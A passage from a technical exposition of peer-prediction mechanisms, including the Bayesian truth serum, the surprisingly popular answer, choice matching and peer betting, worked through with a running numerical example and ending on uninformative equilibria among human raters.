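‖p − v‖² − w = ‖p‖² − 2 p · v,

where p · v is the report's expected payment under belief p. Since ‖p‖² is the same for every report, the report with the smallest adjusted distance is the one with the highest expected payment.

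A designer can therefore start by dividing all possible beliefs into regions, one for each signal. A truthful payment rule exists exactly when these regions form a power diagram. Each region must be convex, because a report that pays best under two beliefs also pays best under any mixture of them. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) introduces a linear programme that tests whether a given division is a power diagram.

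If all the regions meet at one belief that gives every signal a positive probability, the payments are unique except for scaling and for amounts that depend only on the reference report. The designer can then get the most effort under a fixed maximum payment by subtracting as much as he can for each reference report, as in the two-signal case, and then scaling the payments up until the largest one reaches the maximum. Frongillo and Witkowski also showed that every rule of this kind, which asks only for a signal and compares it with one other report, is Miller and colleagues' mechanism for some proper scoring rule.

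### Sequential and coarse reports

Online reviews arrive one after another, and later buyers want to read the earlier ones. Miller and colleagues therefore score each rater against the next and update the prior after every report. But the last rater has no successor and so no reason to be honest, which means the rater before her has none either, and so on back to the first. To prevent this, the designer can hold back the final few reports until they are all in. With ten raters, for example, he can hold back the last three and score the eighth rater against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth.

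Publishing reports also makes later signals less informative. After five reports of h, the product in the running example is good with probability 0.96. The next rater then expects her reference rater to see h with probability 0.841 if she saw h and 0.797 if she saw l, so the gap between the two beliefs has shrunk from 0.176 to 0.044. Jurca and Faltings point out that payments must therefore rise to maintain a given margin, although raters also gain less from lying because one more report hardly changes the product's reputation. They suggest that the designer stop collecting reports once beliefs are precise enough. This all assumes that the product stays the same. If a seller varies her service over time, one buyer's experience may no longer be correlated with the next buyer's.

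Raters' experiences also vary more than the two signals h and l can capture. A diner may have a detailed opinion of a restaurant but can only give it one to five stars. The scoring argument covers continuous signals if raters can report them exactly. If they must choose from a few coarse reports, the designer wants each rater to choose the one closest to what she saw. Miller and colleagues achieve this for products of two kinds, good and bad, when higher signals are stronger evidence of a good product. They divide the probability that the product is good into equal intervals and score each report as if the rater's belief lay in the middle of its interval. They use the quadratic rule because, unlike the logarithmic rule, it always makes a rater prefer the available forecast nearest her belief. They left the general case open, and *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) returned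 to the mismatch twenty years later.

### Risk, taste and differing beliefs

A risk-averse rater may prefer a safe lie to a risky honest report. If the designer knows how she values money, he can adjust the payments to compensate. If he doesn't, he can let the score set her chance of winning a fixed prize, since anyone who maximizes expected utility will want to maximize that chance. He can also average her scores against several reference raters, which evens out differences between their experiences but cannot remove the uncertainty about whether the product is good. Miller and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed signals and equal effort, payments under logarithmic scoring have about a fifth less variance than under quadratic scoring, but no limit on the largest penalty.

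Differences in taste require a more detailed model. A fan of action films and a fan of romantic comedies may see the same film and receive opposite signals. The designer then has to estimate each rater's tastes from her past ratings, much as recommender systems do. Those systems often predict only an average rating, but the designer has to predict the probability of each possible rating.

Past ratings can also supply the prior. Miller and colleagues suggest sorting products into groups by the share of h ratings they received, for example nine groups from 10% to 90%, and using each group's share of all products as its prior probability. This works only if the past ratings were honest, and an operator who adopts the mechanism because they distrust their raters can't safely assume that.

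If a rater's prior differs from the designer's, the forecast he computes from her report may differ from her own, and she may misreport her signal to bring the two closer. Small differences do no harm. With the cut-off at 0.624, a rater who saw l still reports honestly if she gives h a probability of 0.6 instead of the 0.536 the designer assumed. In the auction, the same mistake kept an honest buyer away. In *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings used their computational method to find the lowest payments that tolerate some error of this kind. For larger differences, Miller and colleagues would let raters state their priors as well, preferably before they try the product. Raters would still report the signal separately, because the designer needs it to score others.

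A rater may also know something about her reference rater that is unrelated to her own opinion. Miller and colleagues cite Prendergast's model of a "yes man", an employee who has a view of a project and a hunch about what the boss thinks of it. No scoring rule based on the boss's report can separate the employee's view from the hunch. Sometimes the designer can avoid the problem by asking about both. An economist on a mixed review panel could report separately how good a proposal looks to economists and to computer scientists.

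Any rule that asks raters only for a signal on a single question needs assumptions about their beliefs. Frongillo and Witkowski describe a rater who assigns probabilities of 3/5, 3/20 and 1/4 to the three signals her peer might have seen. Without further assumptions, she could hold that belief after seeing any of the three, but the designer has to decide which signal the belief corresponds to when he sets the payments. If he doesn't know enough to decide, he must ask raters for more than a signal, or ask them about several similar products.

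## The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asked each reporter to answer a question and also to predict what share of all reporters would give each possible answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the reporters together predicted earn the most. The designer doesn't need to know the prior, because the predictions supply the beliefs that the designer in Miller and colleagues' mechanism has to calculate. Researchers have since used the method, usually called BTS, in surveys on subjects from new products to crime.

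### The two scores

Suppose a reporter gives answer k and predicts shares y₁, …, yₘ for the m possible answers. Let x̄ⱼ be the share of reporters who actually give answer j. Let ȳⱼ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for j, so that ln ȳⱼ is the average of the logarithms of those predictions. The reporter's information score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ),

which is positive if her answer is more common than collectively predicted and negative if it is less common. Her prediction score is

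Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ),

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. This is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to shares of a population instead of a single outcome. The designer pays her the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is any positive weight.

In the running example, suppose a very large number of raters try the product. If it is good, 85% of them see h, and if it is bad, 45% do. A rater who saw h doesn't know which share is the actual one. But the prediction score is linear in the actual shares, so she does best to predict the share she expects on average, 0.712. A rater who saw l predicts 0.536. If the product is good, the collective prediction for h is therefore 0.712^0.85 × 0.536^0.15 ≈ 0.682. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

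| | Product is good | Product is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering h | 0.850 | 0.450 |
| Collective prediction for h | 0.682 | 0.609 |
| Information score for h | +0.220 | −0.302 |
| Share answering l | 0.150 | 0.550 |
| Collective prediction for l | 0.310 | 0.375 |
| Information score for l | −0.725 | +0.384 |

A rater who saw h thinks the product has a 0.654 chance of being good. She expects an information score of 0.654 × 0.220 − 0.346 × 0.302, or about 0.04, from answering h and −0.34 from answering l. A rater who saw l thinks the chance is 0.214, so she expects 0.15 from answering l and −0.19 from answering h.

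The rater who saw l still thinks that most others will answer h. When the designer paid for agreement, that belief made her hide her bad experience. Under the truth serum, she does better by reporting it. She loses 0.725 if the product turns out to be good, but she expects a higher information score on average than an honest rater who saw h.

The margin of honesty over lying is 0.38 for a rater who saw h and 0.34 for one who saw l. Under Miller and colleagues' logarithmic payments, the margins were 0.065 and 0.069, although payments in the two schemes span similar ranges. The margins are larger here because the answers of a large population reveal whether the product is good, while one peer's report is only partial evidence.

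### Why one's own answer should be surprisingly common

Under Prelec's theorem, honest answers together with honest predictions form a strict equilibrium. The theorem assumes an infinite population whose signals are independent given the true state, such as the product's quality. All reporters share a prior, which the designer need not know, and update it by Bayes' rule. Reporters with the same signal therefore hold the same belief, and the theorem also assumes that reporters with different signals hold different beliefs. Because the population is infinite, no single reporter can change the shares or the collective predictions. Her answer only determines which information score she receives, and her prediction only affects her prediction score.

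The case with two signals shows why. A rater who saw l expects 46.4% of raters to answer l, while a rater who saw h expects only 28.8%. The collective prediction for l mixes these two numbers, so it must lie below 46.4%. The rater who saw l can work this out without knowing how many raters are in each group. By the same reasoning, a rater who saw h expects the share of raters answering h to exceed the collective prediction.

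This shortcut can fail with three or more answers, because the people who give an answer are not always the ones who predict it most strongly. Someone with a rare, telltale symptom of influenza may expect more coughing in the neighbourhood than someone who merely coughs. The general argument starts from one peer, who has seen s. Let ω be the state. The peer predicts Pr(j | s) for answer j, while the actual share is Pr(j | ω). Once ω is known, the peer's signal adds nothing about anyone else's, so Bayes' rule gives

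Pr(j | ω) / Pr(j | s) = Pr(ω | j, s) / Pr(ω | s).

Since the geometric mean averages logarithms, the information score for answer j is the average over all peers of

ln Pr(ω | j, s) − ln Pr(ω | s).

The first term is a logarithmic score for the forecast of the state that someone would make if they had seen j and knew the peer's signal. The reporter's answer has no effect on the second term. If she saw k, her belief given the peer's signal would be Pr(· | k, s), so the first term has its highest expected value when she answers k. Her expected score is then the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what she and the peer would believe together and what the peer believes alone, which is never negative.

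In the running example, the score of 0.220 for answering h when the product is good is a weighted average of 0.178 against peers who saw h (85%) and 0.462 against peers who saw l (15%). The score is higher against peers who saw l because they learn more from a report of h.

Kong and Schoenebeck, in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), used this connection to simplify Prelec's proof. Averaged over all honest reporters, the information score equals the mutual information between one reporter's signal and the state, given a peer's signal. Mutual information, which is 0.077 here, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and garbling a signal can never increase it.

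### What the designer no longer has to know

The designer needs to know only the list of possible answers. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) confirms an earlier result by Radanovic and Faltings that a mechanism that asks only for signals cannot be truthful for every prior. The previous section's cut-off of 0.624 separates beliefs of 0.712 and 0.536. If the beliefs were instead 0.9 and 0.7, both above it, everyone would report h, and a designer who didn't know the prior couldn't tell that the cut-off was wrong.

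He could instead ask every reporter to write out the whole prior and punish anyone whose version differs from the rest. Cvitanić and colleagues consider this unworkable, since most versions would differ and he would have to punish most people. Predicting how many people will say yes is much easier.

If the weight α is 1, the scores of all reporters sum to zero whatever they report. When the product is good, the 85% of raters who answer h each receive 0.167 in total, and the 15% who answer l each receive −0.948, so the gains and losses cancel. The designer pays only the fixed fee he adds, if any, so he knows the total cost in advance. He probably needs to add a fee, because an honest rater who saw h expects to gain 0.04 on her answer but lose 0.086 on her prediction, and may otherwise refuse to take part. Cvitanić and colleagues suggest treating the scores as points and paying a fixed fee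 plus an amount that depends on the score or rank.

A weight of 1 also corrects a small distortion in finite groups. Suppose there are ten raters, and one of them saw h and answers h. Because her own answer counts towards the share she is predicting, she would maximize the prediction score alone by predicting 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.712 = 0.741. But her prediction also enters the geometric mean against which the designer compares her answer, which gives her a reason to predict a lower share. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which uses BTS as a training reward for a language model, proves that at a weight of 1 the two effects cancel exactly in a group of any size, so her best prediction is 0.712 if the others are honest.

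Finally, the zero-sum score ranks reporters by how much they knew about the state, even though the designer never asks anyone about it. In the truthful equilibrium, each reporter's total score equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual state, minus the population's average of that logarithm. If the product is good, a rater who saw h gave that state a probability of 0.654 and a rater who saw l gave it 0.214. The logarithms differ by 1.116, which matches the gap between their total scores, 0.167 and −0.948, up to rounding.

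### What the score does not secure

Honest reporting is one of several equilibria. If everyone who saw h answers l, everyone who saw l answers h, and all predict accordingly, they earn the same scores as honest raters. Cvitanić and colleagues show that every strict equilibrium of BTS is either honest or a relabelling of this kind. They expect reporters to settle on the honest one because it is the obvious choice.

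The mechanism also has equilibria that are not strict. If every rater answers h and predicts that 100% will do so, everybody scores zero. By the usual convention, a lone rater who answered l would also score zero, because nobody else gave or predicted that answer, so she gains nothing by deviating. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that if a large group adopts any common answering rule and predicts the resulting answers as well as possible, the group's average information score is no higher than if everyone were honest.

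That comparison leaves out the prediction score. With it included, an honest group in the running example averages 0.077 × (1 − α) per rater, while a unanimous group averages zero. Raters as a group therefore gain from honesty only if the weight α is below 1. In the zero-sum version, where α = 1, they do equally well either way, and at higher weights they would score more by agreeing on a single answer.

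BTS also depends on reporters with the same signal having the same belief. With the scores in the table, a rater does best to answer l only if she puts the probability that the product is good below 0.42. A habitual complainer who sees l, as she usually does, might still give the product an even chance of being good. She would then expect a higher score from lying and answering h.

Group size also matters, because in a small group a reporter's own answer noticeably raises the share of reporters who give it. Prelec's result holds for finite groups above a certain size, but Mytsyk and colleagues point out that this size depends on the prior and that nobody can work it out in practice. Witkowski and Parkes, among others, later built versions for small groups. The logarithms can also make scores infinite. If a single reporter predicts 0% for an answer that somebody gives, her penalty is infinite,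 and the collective prediction for that answer falls to zero, which makes its information score infinite. The designer can prevent this by rejecting predictions of exactly 0% or 100%.

### When the payments must be logarithmic

Miller and colleagues' mechanism works with any strictly proper scoring rule, but BTS uses logarithms throughout. Cvitanić and colleagues investigate when a designer must use them. They assume an unlimited population and look for payments that keep reporters honest under every common prior.

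Under their main condition, posterior locality, a reporter's payment in the truthful equilibrium may depend only on how common each signal is and on the probabilities that holders of each signal gave to the state that actually occurred. It may not depend on how they divided the remaining probability among the other states. The condition suits a designer who wants to identify experts and considers whoever gave the actual state the highest probability the best informed.

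A similar result for a single forecaster explains the logarithm. Suppose she earns F(p) when she gave probability p to the outcome that occurred. Honesty can be her best choice only if p × F′(p) is the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, F′(p) must then be a constant divided by p, so F is a logarithm. With two outcomes, one probability determines the other, and the quadratic rule also works.

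With many reporters, the payments may also depend on what the others believed, so truthful payments need not be purely logarithmic. For three signals, Cvitanić and colleagues construct a truthful payment that adds fourth-degree terms in the holders' probabilities to a large multiple of the logarithm. They exclude such cases with a second condition, "separation of variables", which limits how far the probabilities of third parties can influence the difference between two reporters' payments.

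Their theorem requires at least three possible states and some smoothness and symmetry. Under these conditions, truthful payments that sum to zero must equal the zero-sum BTS scores, up to a scale factor that may depend on how common each signal is. The running example has only two states, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

A second theorem drops separation of variables. It shows that any truthful payments with posterior locality rank reporters by the probability they gave to the actual state. In the running example, let G be how much more a holder of h earns than a holder of l if the product is good, and B how much more she earns if it is bad. Neither may want to copy the other, so

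0.654 G + 0.346 B > 0 and 0.214 G + 0.786 B < 0.

One of G and B must be positive and the other negative. The holder of h gives a higher probability to the good state, so G must be positive. Whoever gave the actual state the higher probability therefore earns more.

Cvitanić and colleagues acknowledge that many other mechanisms are truthful without a known prior, if the designer wants honesty and has no interest in ranking reporters. The theorem restricts the equilibrium payments but not the questions used to produce them, so a designer could get the same payments by asking everyone to list each possible distribution of answers with its probability. BTS needs only an answer and a prediction from each reporter. The result also depends on the unlimited population, because with any finite number of reporters, no payments that sum to zero and satisfy posterior locality are truthful for every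 prior.

In a companion paper, *Game of duels*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues derive BTS from seven conditions modelled on the axioms of information theory. Additivity is the condition that singles out BTS from a larger family of ranking rules.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A high information score doesn't mean that an answer is correct. Raters who had a bad experience with a good product lose 0.725 for truthfully saying so. Some questions, though, have a correct answer that the designer doesn't know. For these, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share exceeds its average predicted share by the most. This rule uses the same two questions as BTS, but it selects an answer instead of paying respondents.

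One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it as a large historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this tend to expect others to get it wrong, so both groups predict many votes for yes. The actual share of yes votes is lower than predicted, so the rule correctly selects no.

Prelec and colleagues use a stylized comparison with Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina, to show why votes and confidence alone are not enough. They assume that two-thirds of people vote yes on each question. If Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, 20 out of 21 people would vote yes. If Columbia were not the capital of South Carolina, only one in six would. Before voting, people favor yes for Philadelphia at odds of 7 to 5 and favor no for Columbia at odds of 2 to 1.

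| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Actual share of yes votes | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Share of yes votes predicted by yes voters | 0.857 | 0.500 |
| Share of yes votes predicted by no voters | 0.714 | 0.250 |
| Average prediction for yes | 0.810 | 0.417 |

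The votes and the confidence are identical for the two questions, so any method based only on these must get one of the questions wrong. The predictions differ because they reflect how people would have voted if the facts had been different. In this model, each prediction is a weighted average of the share of yes votes when yes is correct and the share when it isn't. An answer always gets more votes when it is correct than when it isn't, so the correct answer's actual share exceeds the average prediction.

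Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the market prices of twentieth-century artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items where they also asked about confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

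Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predicted splits were close to even and so rarely overturned the majority. Art professionals were reluctant to call any work expensive. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 piece above $30,000, while the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

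The rule is theoretically guaranteed to find the best answer given the respondents' combined evidence, but that answer may be wrong if the evidence is misleading. The rule also relies on people having some idea of what others think. The economist Aurélien Baillon told MIT News, in *Better wisdom from crowds*, that respondents without such an idea might choose at random. If predictions are split 50/50, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority answer.

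The rule pays no one, so it also gives no protection against manipulation. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict an unrealistically low share for it. Prelec and colleagues recommend adding BTS payments when a topic is controversial enough to make this a risk. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) combines selection and payment differently. The designer pays some reporters for predicting the population's average belief and uses their predictions to work out the true state. He then pays everyone else for their beliefs about that state with an ordinary proper scoring rule, as if he had observed it.

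## Small groups, unknown priors and simple bets

With the truth serum, the designer doesn't need to know the prior, but the group must be large. Witkowski and Parkes (2014) show how it can fail with three raters in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, a corrected version of a 2012 conference paper. In their example from the first section, the better of two states has probability 0.7. Under Prelec's formula for finite groups, a rater who saw h expects a score of −0.45 if she is honest and +0.30 if she answers l. Their own mechanism uses the same two questions and makes honesty a strict equilibrium in any group of three or more, but it allows only two possible answers.

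### Shifting a peer's prediction

Each rater says whether she saw h or l and predicts the share of raters who see h. To score her answer, the designer takes a second rater's prediction y and shifts it by δ = min(y, 1 − y), up if the first rater answered h and down if she answered l. He uses the quadratic rule to score the result as if it were her forecast of a third rater's answer. He then scores her own prediction against the third rater's answer and pays her the sum of the two scores.

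In the running example, a second rater who saw h predicts 0.712, which the designer shifts to 1 or 0.423. A second rater who saw l predicts 0.536, which the designer shifts to 1 or 0.071. The third column of the table gives the probability the reporter would assign to the third rater seeing h if she also knew what the second rater saw.

| Reporter saw | Second rater saw | Belief given both signals | Shifted up | Shifted down | Nearer to the belief |
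|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | h | 0.762 | 1 | 0.423 | up |
| h | l | 0.586 | 1 | 0.071 | up |
| l | h | 0.586 | 1 | 0.423 | down |
| l | l | 0.478 | 1 | 0.071 | down |

The reporter doesn't know which row applies, but she doesn't need to, because the honest shift is nearer in every row.

This holds for any shared prior. An honest second rater's prediction y is based on one signal. Adding another h would raise it and adding an l would lower it, so the reporter's belief given both signals is above y if she saw h and below y if she saw l. The two shifted predictions are equally far from y on opposite sides, so the one on the same side as her belief is nearer to it and pays more under the quadratic rule. Averaged over what the second rater might have seen, the reporter gains 0.069 from honesty if she saw h and 0.128 if she saw l.

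The logarithmic rule would not work here, because any prediction of 0.5 or more becomes 1 when shifted up, and the penalty for a forecast of 1 is infinite if the third rater answers l.

Every payment lies between 0 and 2, so no rater owes the designer money. With four or more raters, the designer can fix the total cost by leaving one rater, chosen at random, out of the scoring and paying her whatever remains of the budget. In an online poll, he can score raters in groups of three and publish each group's answers immediately.

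### More than two answers

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) compares each rater with a single peer. If both give answer x, the rater receives 1/y(x), where y(x) is the share that the peer predicted for x. If their answers differ, she receives nothing for her answer. Either way, she also earns a proper score for her own prediction.

This fixes the simple payment for agreement. A rater who saw l expects her peer to answer l with probability 0.464. An honest peer who answers l predicts the same share for l, so a match pays 1/0.464 = 2.15 and her expected payment is 1. If she answers h instead, she is more likely to match, with probability 0.536, but a peer who answers h predicts a share of 0.712 for h, so a match pays only 1/0.712 = 1.40 and her expected payment falls to 0.75.

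In general, a rater who saw s and answers x expects Pr(x | s) / Pr(x | x). An honest answer makes this ratio 1, and any other answer makes it smaller, provided that people who saw x think a peer is more likely to have seen x than other raters do. Radanovic and Faltings call this the self-predicting condition. In their example with three answers, a reporter who saw 0 believes that her peer saw 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. She thinks 1 is the most likely answer, but someone who saw 1 gives it a probability of 0.6. She therefore expects 1 from answering 0, 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 from answering 1 and 0.6 from answering 2.

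The condition can fail in cases like the influenza example of the previous section, where someone with the telltale symptom would earn more by reporting a cough. Radanovic and Faltings prove that, with three or more answers, no scheme that scores the answer and the prediction separately is truthful for every shared prior. *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) proposes a mechanism for small groups that does not need the condition and allows continuous signals if the prior is smooth enough. The 2013 payments also have no fixed ceiling. Matching a peer's answer pays 100 if she predicted a share of only 1% for that answer.

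### Asking before and after the experience

If raters have different priors, a rater's belief no longer reveals their signal. In the example with the 0.7 prior, a buyer who has a bad experience with a camera believes the next buyer has a 34% chance of a good experience. A pessimist who initially thought the camera had a 6% chance of being good would hold the same belief after a good experience.

In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes separate the two cases by asking for the belief twice. When the buyer orders the camera, the shop asks her how likely another buyer is to be satisfied, and it asks again once she has used it. If her answer falls from 0.59 to 0.34, the shop infers a bad experience. The pessimist's answer would rise from 0.14 to 0.34, so the shop would infer a good one. Buyers may disagree about everything else, as long as each thinks that a good experience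 makes another buyer's satisfaction more likely.

The shop pays the buyer a proper score for each of her two predictions, using the experience it infers for another buyer as the outcome. What it infers about her own experience affects only somebody else's payment, so she has no reason to distort either prediction. Under the quadratic rule, predictions of 0.59 and 0.34 earn 1.40 in total if the other buyer was satisfied and 1.54 if she was not. (The paper gives 1.54 for a satisfied buyer, but its formula yields 1.40.)

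A variant replaces the second prediction with a plain report of the experience. The designer combines the buyer's earlier prediction y with her report x, which is 1 for a good experience and 0 for a bad one, into the forecast

(1 − 2δ)y + 2δx

and scores it with the quadratic rule. With δ = 0.2, a prediction of 0.59 becomes 0.354 after a bad report, close to her actual belief of 0.34. The weight δ must not exceed the gap between the beliefs that the two experiences produce, which is 0.42 here. In the running example the gap is only 0.176, so δ = 0.2 would be too large. A rater could then predict 0.417 and report h whatever happened, which would fix the forecast at 0.65, her true belief beforehand. This would earn her more than honesty, because honest reports would move the forecast much further than her belief. The designer therefore needs to know a minimum for how much an experience changes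 anyone's belief.

Both versions work with just two people but handle only two signals. They also require the designer to reach people before they have the experience in question. A hotel site can ask guests at booking and again after the stay, but a pollster usually meets people who already hold an opinion.

### Matching people who answer alike

Choice matching lets the designer use almost any task that reveals how people with different answers differ. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, pay each respondent partly for her own performance on the task and partly for that of the people who gave the same answer. In the standard version, the respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how the others will answer. She receives

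λS + (1 − λ)S̄,

where S is the score of her own prediction, S̄ is the average prediction score of the other respondents who chose her answer, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Any strictly proper scoring rule will do.

Suppose a rater who saw l expects 53.6% of the others to answer h. Honest raters who answer l make the same prediction, which she considers the best possible. If she answers h instead, she shares the score of people who predicted 71.2%. In a large group, she expects this to lose her 0.062 on that part of her payment under the quadratic rule, the same loss as under the original mechanism with quadratic scores. In both cases her answer selects a forecast, but under choice matching the forecast comes from other respondents, so the designer doesn't need to know the prior.

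A respondent receives zero if any possible answer is missing from the others' responses. Her own answer cannot affect whether one is missing, so this rule gives her no reason to lie. Cvitanić and colleagues need at least two more respondents than possible answers. With only one more, a respondent could be paid only if the others had given each answer exactly once, so everyone would make the same prediction.

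The proof assumes that respondents share a prior and that those with the same honest answer make the same prediction. Real predictions vary, but honesty remains the best reply if each respondent's belief is closer to the predictions of people who share her honest answer than to the predictions of other groups. Psychologists have found that people's own characteristics correlate strongly with what they expect of others. This does not hold for characteristics whose distribution everyone knows, such as gender. The designer can then ask for gender and favourite drink together, if people don't know how the two are related, or use another task, such as a choice between products.

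The designer can also ask only some respondents for predictions. The rest answer a single question and receive the average score of the predictors who chose the same answer.

### Bets in place of probabilities

Most respondents are not used to stating probabilities, and scoring rules are hard to explain. Researchers who used the truth serum in surveys have sometimes told people only that it rewards honesty. In *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, Baillon (2017) replaces the prediction with a trade in an asset whose final value is the share of yes answers to a question. Someone who would answer yes expects a higher share than someone who would answer no, so her position in the market reveals her answer.

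If the question is whether a product gave a good experience, raters in the running example value the asset at 0.712 after seeing h and 0.536 after seeing l. At any price between these values, those who saw h want to buy and those who saw l want to sell. At a price of 0.5 everyone would want to buy, and at 0.75 everyone would want to sell. Baillon's market doesn't require knowledge of the prior or stated beliefs about others, but it assumes that respondents share a prior and are indifferent to risk.

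In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) reduce the procedure to one question by announcing a price, which is the share of yes answers that everyone expected before consulting their own experience. Respondents bet that the actual share will be higher, which counts as a yes, or lower, which counts as a no. Someone who bets on a higher share receives the actual share minus the price, times a fixed stake, and someone who bets on a lower share receives the opposite amount. If everyone makes the same bet, the designer cancels all bets.

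In the running example, the price is 0.65. In a large group of honest raters, the share of yes answers is 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. A bet on a share above 0.65, with a stake of 10, therefore wins 2 if the product is good and loses 2 if it is bad.

| | Product is good | Product is bad | Expected after seeing h | Expected after seeing l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a higher share | +2 | −2 | +0.62 | −1.14 |
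| Bet on a lower share | −2 | +2 | −0.62 | +1.14 |

A rater who saw l still expects most people to say yes, but only 53.6% rather than 65%, so she bets on a lower share. A rater who never tries the product expects zero from either bet. Trying it first raises her expected winnings to 0.8, which is worth the effort if she would do it for less than that. A higher stake also helps outweigh a mild stigma attached to one of the answers.

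Baillon and colleagues say they borrow the side bet from Crémer and McLean. An honest buyer in the auction only broke even on her bet, but an honest respondent in peer betting profits on average.

The respondents and the designer need to agree only on the expected share, not on the whole prior. Such agreement is plausible if the question is new and nobody has a reason to favour either answer, or if the designer publishes the result of an earlier survey. If the bet is set at 65% but a rater had expected 80%, a bad experience may lower her estimate only to 70%. She will then still bet on more than 65% and so give the wrong answer.

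*Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) uses a second item as the benchmark, which removes the need for an agreed price. In Top-Flop betting, someone who has previewed a film bets that its rating will be higher ("top") or lower ("flop") than that of another, randomly chosen film. In Threshold betting, she chooses which of the two films to bet on and wins if its rating exceeds a given threshold.

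The ratings can come from an outside source or from other people's bets. In the smallest version of the game, two people rate product A and two others rate product B. Suppose the products' qualities are independent. In the Threshold version, a rater of A bets on either the other A rater or one B rater, and wins if that person reports h. After seeing h, she gives the other A rater a 0.712 chance of reporting h and the B rater a 0.65 chance, so she bets on the A rater. After seeing l, the chances are 0.536 and 0.65, so she bets on the B rater.

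In the Top-Flop version, she wins only if the two reports differ in the direction she chose. After seeing l, she expects "flop" to win with probability 0.464 × 0.65 = 0.302 and "top" with probability 0.536 × 0.35 = 0.188. After seeing h, "top" wins with probability 0.249 and "flop" with probability 0.188.

People may have different priors here, because each compares the two items by her own standards. Someone who expects to dislike most products expects to dislike B too, so a bad experience with A still makes B the better bet. Each person must expect the same of both items beforehand and think that her experience is stronger evidence about her own item's rating than about the other's. Top-Flop bets also require the ratings to be independent. Every winning bet pays the same prize, so risk aversion doesn't matter, and people only have to prefer the bet more likely to win.

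Films of a similar kind may meet these conditions, but election candidates and hotels whose ratings are already public probably don't. A company could also use the method for products that don't exist yet. It could tell each group of consumers about one possible feature and let them bet on whether more people would pay $100 extra for it than for another feature. These bets, like those in peer betting, allow only two answers.

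| Mechanism | What respondents provide | Group size | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust truth serum | Yes-or-no answer and a prediction | 3 or more | Nothing about the shared prior |
| Radanovic and Faltings (2013) | Answer and predicted shares | 2 or more | That the self-predicting condition holds |
| Beliefs before and after | Two predictions | 2 or more | Nothing about individual priors |
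| Belief before, answer after | Prediction and yes-or-no answer | 2 or more | A minimum effect of experience on belief |
| Choice matching | Answer and, from some or all, a prediction or other task | At least 2 more than the number of answers | That people who answer alike have similar beliefs |
| Bayesian market | Yes-or-no answer and a trade | Enough for both answers to occur | Nothing about the shared prior |
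| Peer betting | One bet | Large | The share of yes answers that people expect beforehand |
| Top-Flop and Threshold bets | One bet | 4 or more, or 1 with outside ratings | That people expect the same of all items beforehand |

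## Equilibria in which reporters agree without telling the truth

The mechanisms so far make honesty a best reply if the others are honest, but the proofs don't guarantee that the others will be. Under the logarithmic payments of the original mechanism, honest raters in the running example average −0.632 each. If every rater says h whatever she saw, each receives −0.340, a higher score. This is also an equilibrium, because a rater who switched to l while the others kept saying h would lower her score.

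When everyone reports h, each reporter is paid well because the designer treats a report of h as a forecast that another reporter will say h with probability 0.712, and the other reporter always does. Honest reports are harder to predict because they vary with people's experiences, and the scoring rule pays more for better predictions.

Raters who always say h also avoid the effort of trying the product. Trying it earns a rater an extra 0.024 if the others are honest, but nothing extra if they always say h. Larger payments don't solve this. Multiplying payments by 41.5 is just enough to cover one unit of effort when the others are honest, but it also raises the advantage of unanimous h over honesty from 0.29 to 12.1, not counting the effort saved.

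### Seven equilibria in one example

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) finds every equilibrium of the original mechanism for two signals. It assumes that all pairs of raters are alike and that seeing a signal makes a rater think others are more likely to have seen it. Under these assumptions, a strictly proper scoring rule gives between seven and nine equilibria, and in each one all raters use the same strategy. The paper's formulas give seven for the running example with logarithmic payments.

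| After seeing h, a rater reports | After seeing l, she reports | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| h | h | −0.340 |
| h | h with probability 0.195, otherwise l | −0.595 |
| h | l | −0.632 |
| h with probability 0.475, otherwise l | h | −0.648 |
| h with probability 0.626, otherwise l | the same | −0.678 |
| h with probability 0.880, otherwise l | l | −0.685 |
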